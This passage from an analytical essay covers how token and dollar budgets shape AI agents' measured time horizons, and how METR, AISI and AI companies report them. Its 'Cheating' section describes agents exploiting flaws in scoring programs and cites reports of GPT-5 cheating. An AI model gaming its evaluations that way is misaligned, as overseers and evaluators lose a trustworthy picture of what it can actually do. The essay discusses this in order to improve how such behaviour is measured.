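### Disputes about data and disputes about what to measure

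Ord and Woodruff differ mainly in how they calculated the hourly cost. Ord defined it as the cost of a task at the horizon divided by the task's length. Woodruff measured something close to this, but only for successful runs. Ord had no costs for individual tasks, so he used the spending limit instead. The run data are therefore better evidence of the hourly cost as Ord defined it.

METR could settle most of the remaining factual disagreements by publishing how many input and output tokens each run used, each model's prices at release, and the cost of failed runs. It could also run several generations of models in one scaffold, and test them on small budgets disclosed to them in advance.

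Other disagreements would survive perfect data because they depend on what the figure is for:

- An employer with a stream of similar tasks needs the average cost of all runs, failures included. A median over successes is too low for this purpose, and the spending limit is too high.
- Someone deciding whether to raise the limit needs the cost of the extra successes. Near the plateau these are expensive per minute added to the horizon, as Ord says, though each may still be cheap next to the wage for that particular task.
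- A forecaster who wants to know when most firms will use agents for day-long tasks needs the cost at release and the rate at which it falls afterwards.

METR's July 2026 note on capability metrics distinguishes giving an agent the same budget for every task from setting an average budget and moving money to the tasks that need it. Ord's chart uses the same limit for a two-minute task and a 16-hour one. An employer would more likely tie the limit to the length of the task, as the affordable horizon does.

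Exam-style benchmarks give Ord's concern some support from outside METR's data. *The Price of Progress* found that much of the recent progress on them required more expensive models, even though the price of reaching any given score fell quickly. The questions on these benchmarks don't get longer, so longer tasks can't explain the higher cost. Newer models solve harder questions, which may also take a human more work, but nobody has timed people on most of them, so the added cost can't be compared with a human wage.

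## Which budget should be reported with a time horizon?

The right budget depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker needs to know what a model can do with as many tokens as it can use. An employer needs to know what a model can do for less than a worker's wage, and someone tracking progress needs the same budget rule for every model. Two models can rank differently under these budgets.

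This table compares two hypothetical models. Model X costs $1 per million tokens and stops improving early, while model Y costs $5 per million and keeps improving for longer. The horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time if it can use up to the limit on that task.

| Token limit per task | X: cost at the limit | X: horizon | Y: cost at the limit | Y: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
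| 2 million | $2 | 1 hour | $10 | 45 minutes |
| 6 million | $6 | 2 hours | $30 | 3 hours |
| 10 million | $10 | 2.5 hours | $50 | 5 hours |
| 30 million | $30 | 3 hours | $150 | 10 hours |
| 100 million | $100 | 3 hours | $500 | 12 hours |

The next table compares the models under different rules, with a human wage of $150 an hour.

| Rule | X | Y | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million tokens per task | 2 hours | 3 hours | Y |
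| $10 per task | 2.5 hours | 45 minutes | X |
| Cost ratio of at most 2% | 2 hours | Under 45 minutes | X |
| Cost ratio of at most 10% | 3 hours | 10 hours | Y |

A cap on the cost ratio makes the budget grow with the length of the task. A 10% cap allows $150 for a ten-hour task, which is just enough for Y to complete it half the time. A 2% cap allows only $30, a fifth of what Y needs.

### Matching the budget to the question

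#### What could a well-funded user do?

Answering this question requires a budget on the plateau, where more tokens no longer raise the score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, AISI treats it as a lower bound, and the evaluator should report it as one. An evaluator who stopped at 6 million tokens would report a horizon of three hours for model Y, a quarter of its full horizon.

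AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable only if at least two independent runs solve it, so that one lucky run can't extend the curve. They add that the low-budget end of the curve matters for safety because it indicates what people with little money could do.

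AISI has also suggested looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. Cost per success is high at very low limits because hardly any runs succeed, and at very high limits because money is spent on long runs that were never going to succeed. On their difficult cyber tasks, AISI and Irregular found that it fell and then rose as the limit increased. The table gives a made-up example with 100 runs at each limit, where every failed run uses its whole budget.

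| Limit per run | Successes | Spent on successes | Spent on failures | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $2 | $98 | $50 |
| $5 | 25 | $75 | $375 | $18 |
| $50 | 40 | $320 | $3,000 | $83 |

The $5 limit suits a buyer who can give the unsolved tasks to someone else. It is a poor choice for judging danger because it excludes 15 of the 40 successes, and an attacker might be willing to pay $83 for one of them.

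#### Will it replace paid work?

Here the budget should depend on the wage, as it does in the affordable horizon. In a July 2026 note, METR calls equal spending on the human and the agent a natural choice because it is easy to interpret. That budget is too high for an employer, because an attempt at the 50% horizon saves only half the wage on average. If checking costs 12.5% of the wage, the agent must cost less than 37.5% of the wage on average for the attempt to be worthwhile. At the 80% horizon, the limit is 67.5%.

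#### Are models improving?

Measuring a trend requires one budget rule for all models, and each candidate rule has a drawback. A fixed token limit is simple, but a limit that is generous for one generation of models can be too tight for the next. MIRI found that performance levelled off at some token budget in every release period it studied, but that this budget grew over time.

A fixed dollar limit avoids some of this because falling prices let it buy more tokens each year, but the trend then includes the effect of price cuts. If model Y's price fell from $5 to $1 per million tokens, its horizon at $10 would rise from 45 minutes to five hours without any change to the model. Price cuts also affect the trend under a fixed cost ratio, but that is still the best rule for tracking how agents compare with paid labour.

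METR's rule is to give each model enough tokens for its performance to plateau. This tracks the best available performance, but the budget can grow from model to model without the chart showing it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets, over a wide range that all the models share.

Evaluators can't easily apply a new rule to old models. When METR (2026) introduced its current task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. It makes sense to run each new model with a large budget while it is available and record when it used its tokens, because evaluators can later rescore those runs at a lower limit but not at a higher one.

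### The case for publishing the whole curve

A curve of performance against compute lets each reader choose a budget. AISI recommends publishing one, especially when performance may still be rising with more compute. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML. He argued that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, their policies for managing dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

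In July 2026, METR cited Brown's call when it proposed the expenditure horizon. It acknowledged that the time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget for tokens, experiments or calendar time. METR thinks this matters little if agents' performance levels off at a cost well below a human's, but becomes important if agents are still improving when they cost about as much as a person. In its note on metrics, METR points out that a single score is fine when the curve of performance against spending is flat.

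A token curve still depends on how the agent could use its tokens, so two evaluators could both report "5 million tokens" and get very different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of 5 million tokens with ten runs of 500,000. The average success rate was 42% with one run and 61% when a success in any of the ten runs counted. On the same benchmark, letting agents submit more than one answer added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right.

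Most of these curves have a log scale for cost, which can make expensive gains look cheap. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a chart means the cost of each further percentage point grows exponentially. If every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points, reaching 80% costs a thousand times as much as reaching 50%. A chart should therefore mark a few budgets in dollars.

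### What evaluators disclose

AISI comes closest to following its own advice. It has published curves for several benchmarks and says it now tests frontier models at multiple budgets and reports how reliably they succeed at each. Its cyber trend, measured at 2.5 million tokens, is a deliberate exception.

METR publishes a lot of data but says little about budgets next to its headline figures. Its main time horizons page gives each model's 50% and 80% horizons and the fitted success curve, with links to the analysis code and raw data. The page mentions a token limit and a time limit for each run but doesn't give a figure for either, and its main chart shows one horizon per model with no budget. METR did publish curves against spending or tokens in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Woodruff's reanalysis shows that outsiders can build similar curves from the run data.

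AI companies vary in how much they report about an agent's budget. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks, compares its scores on AI research tasks with what a human achieved in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. METR says the cards for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 use similar thresholds. From a pass on such a test, readers learn how long the human worked but not how much the agent spent. OpenAI gave more detail in May 2026, when its model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. The company reported how the chance of solving the problem changed with the amount of compute.

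Benchmarks and leaderboards often state their limits in units that are hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues found limits in output tokens, turns and hours. To compare them, they counted the tokens their own agents had used by the time each limit would have stopped them. For SWE-Bench Pro, the usual limits corresponded to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a 34-fold range.

Some leaderboards name only the reasoning setting. Signal to Noise, a newsletter, quotes scores on a chess benchmark of 10% for Claude Opus with "64k thinking" and 49% for GPT-5.2 on "x-high". The first label is a token count and the second is a company's name for a setting, so a reader can't tell which model was allowed more reasoning. Other leaderboards disclose more. The AcademiClaw figures that Codesota copied include average tokens, tool calls and minutes per task, and PostTrainBench notes when someone prompted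 a model to keep going.

### Why full reporting is difficult

#### The price of long runs

Brown, quoted in Signal to Noise, points out that a benchmark can require dozens of queries on hundreds of problems. Measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference could therefore cost billions of dollars per release.

The 1,000 or so runs in a METR evaluation would cost $10,000 at $10 each, but $10 million at $10,000 each, as in the NanoGPT experiment. AISI reserves very large budgets for the hardest tasks and is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs. Evaluators can also save money by extending only the runs that hit the budget limit, if they saved the agent's state.

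#### Prices and token counts

Costs in dollars go out of date as prices change. If evaluators publish the number of input, cached input and output tokens for each run, along with the prices at the time, anyone can recalculate the cost. Evaluators should report the cost of experiments separately.

Token counts are also hard to compare between models because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, differs between model families. If the same transcript is 1 million tokens for one model and 1.3 million for another, a limit of 5 million tokens allows the second model about 23% less text.

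Counting characters instead would remove that difference, but many companies charge for reasoning that they don't show in full. An evaluator has to rely on the company's token count for the hidden part and can't check whether the model used those tokens for new ideas or for rechecking a finished answer. Token budgets are therefore most useful for comparing runs of the same model. For comparisons between companies, dollar budgets are usually better, though they depend on each company's pricing.

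#### Cheating

A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose an agent that can't solve a task has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw for every million tokens it uses. It will pass by cheating in about 5% of runs after 5 million tokens and 39% after 50 million. Its measured success rate would keep rising with the budget even though it had made no progress on the task itself.

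The real rate of cheating is uncertain and probably varies a lot between models and tasks, but it is high enough to matter. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Reviewing suspicious runs takes longer as transcripts grow. Treating every cheat as a failure can also make the measured horizon too short, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

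### What a horizon report should state

A reader needs the following to interpret a time horizon:

- The success rate, the task suite and the source of the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals of METR's horizons by 14%.
- The exact model, reasoning setting and scaffold, including how the scaffold shortens old transcripts.
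- The limits on tokens, hours and experiments, which tokens count towards the limit, and whether the agent knew about the limits.
- The number of attempts, what feedback the agent got, and which answer counted.
- The horizon at several budgets, whether it was still rising at the largest one, and how many failed runs hit the limit.
- The tokens and dollars spent on successful and failed runs, with the prices and their date.
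- The horizon with and without the runs that reviewers judged to be cheating.
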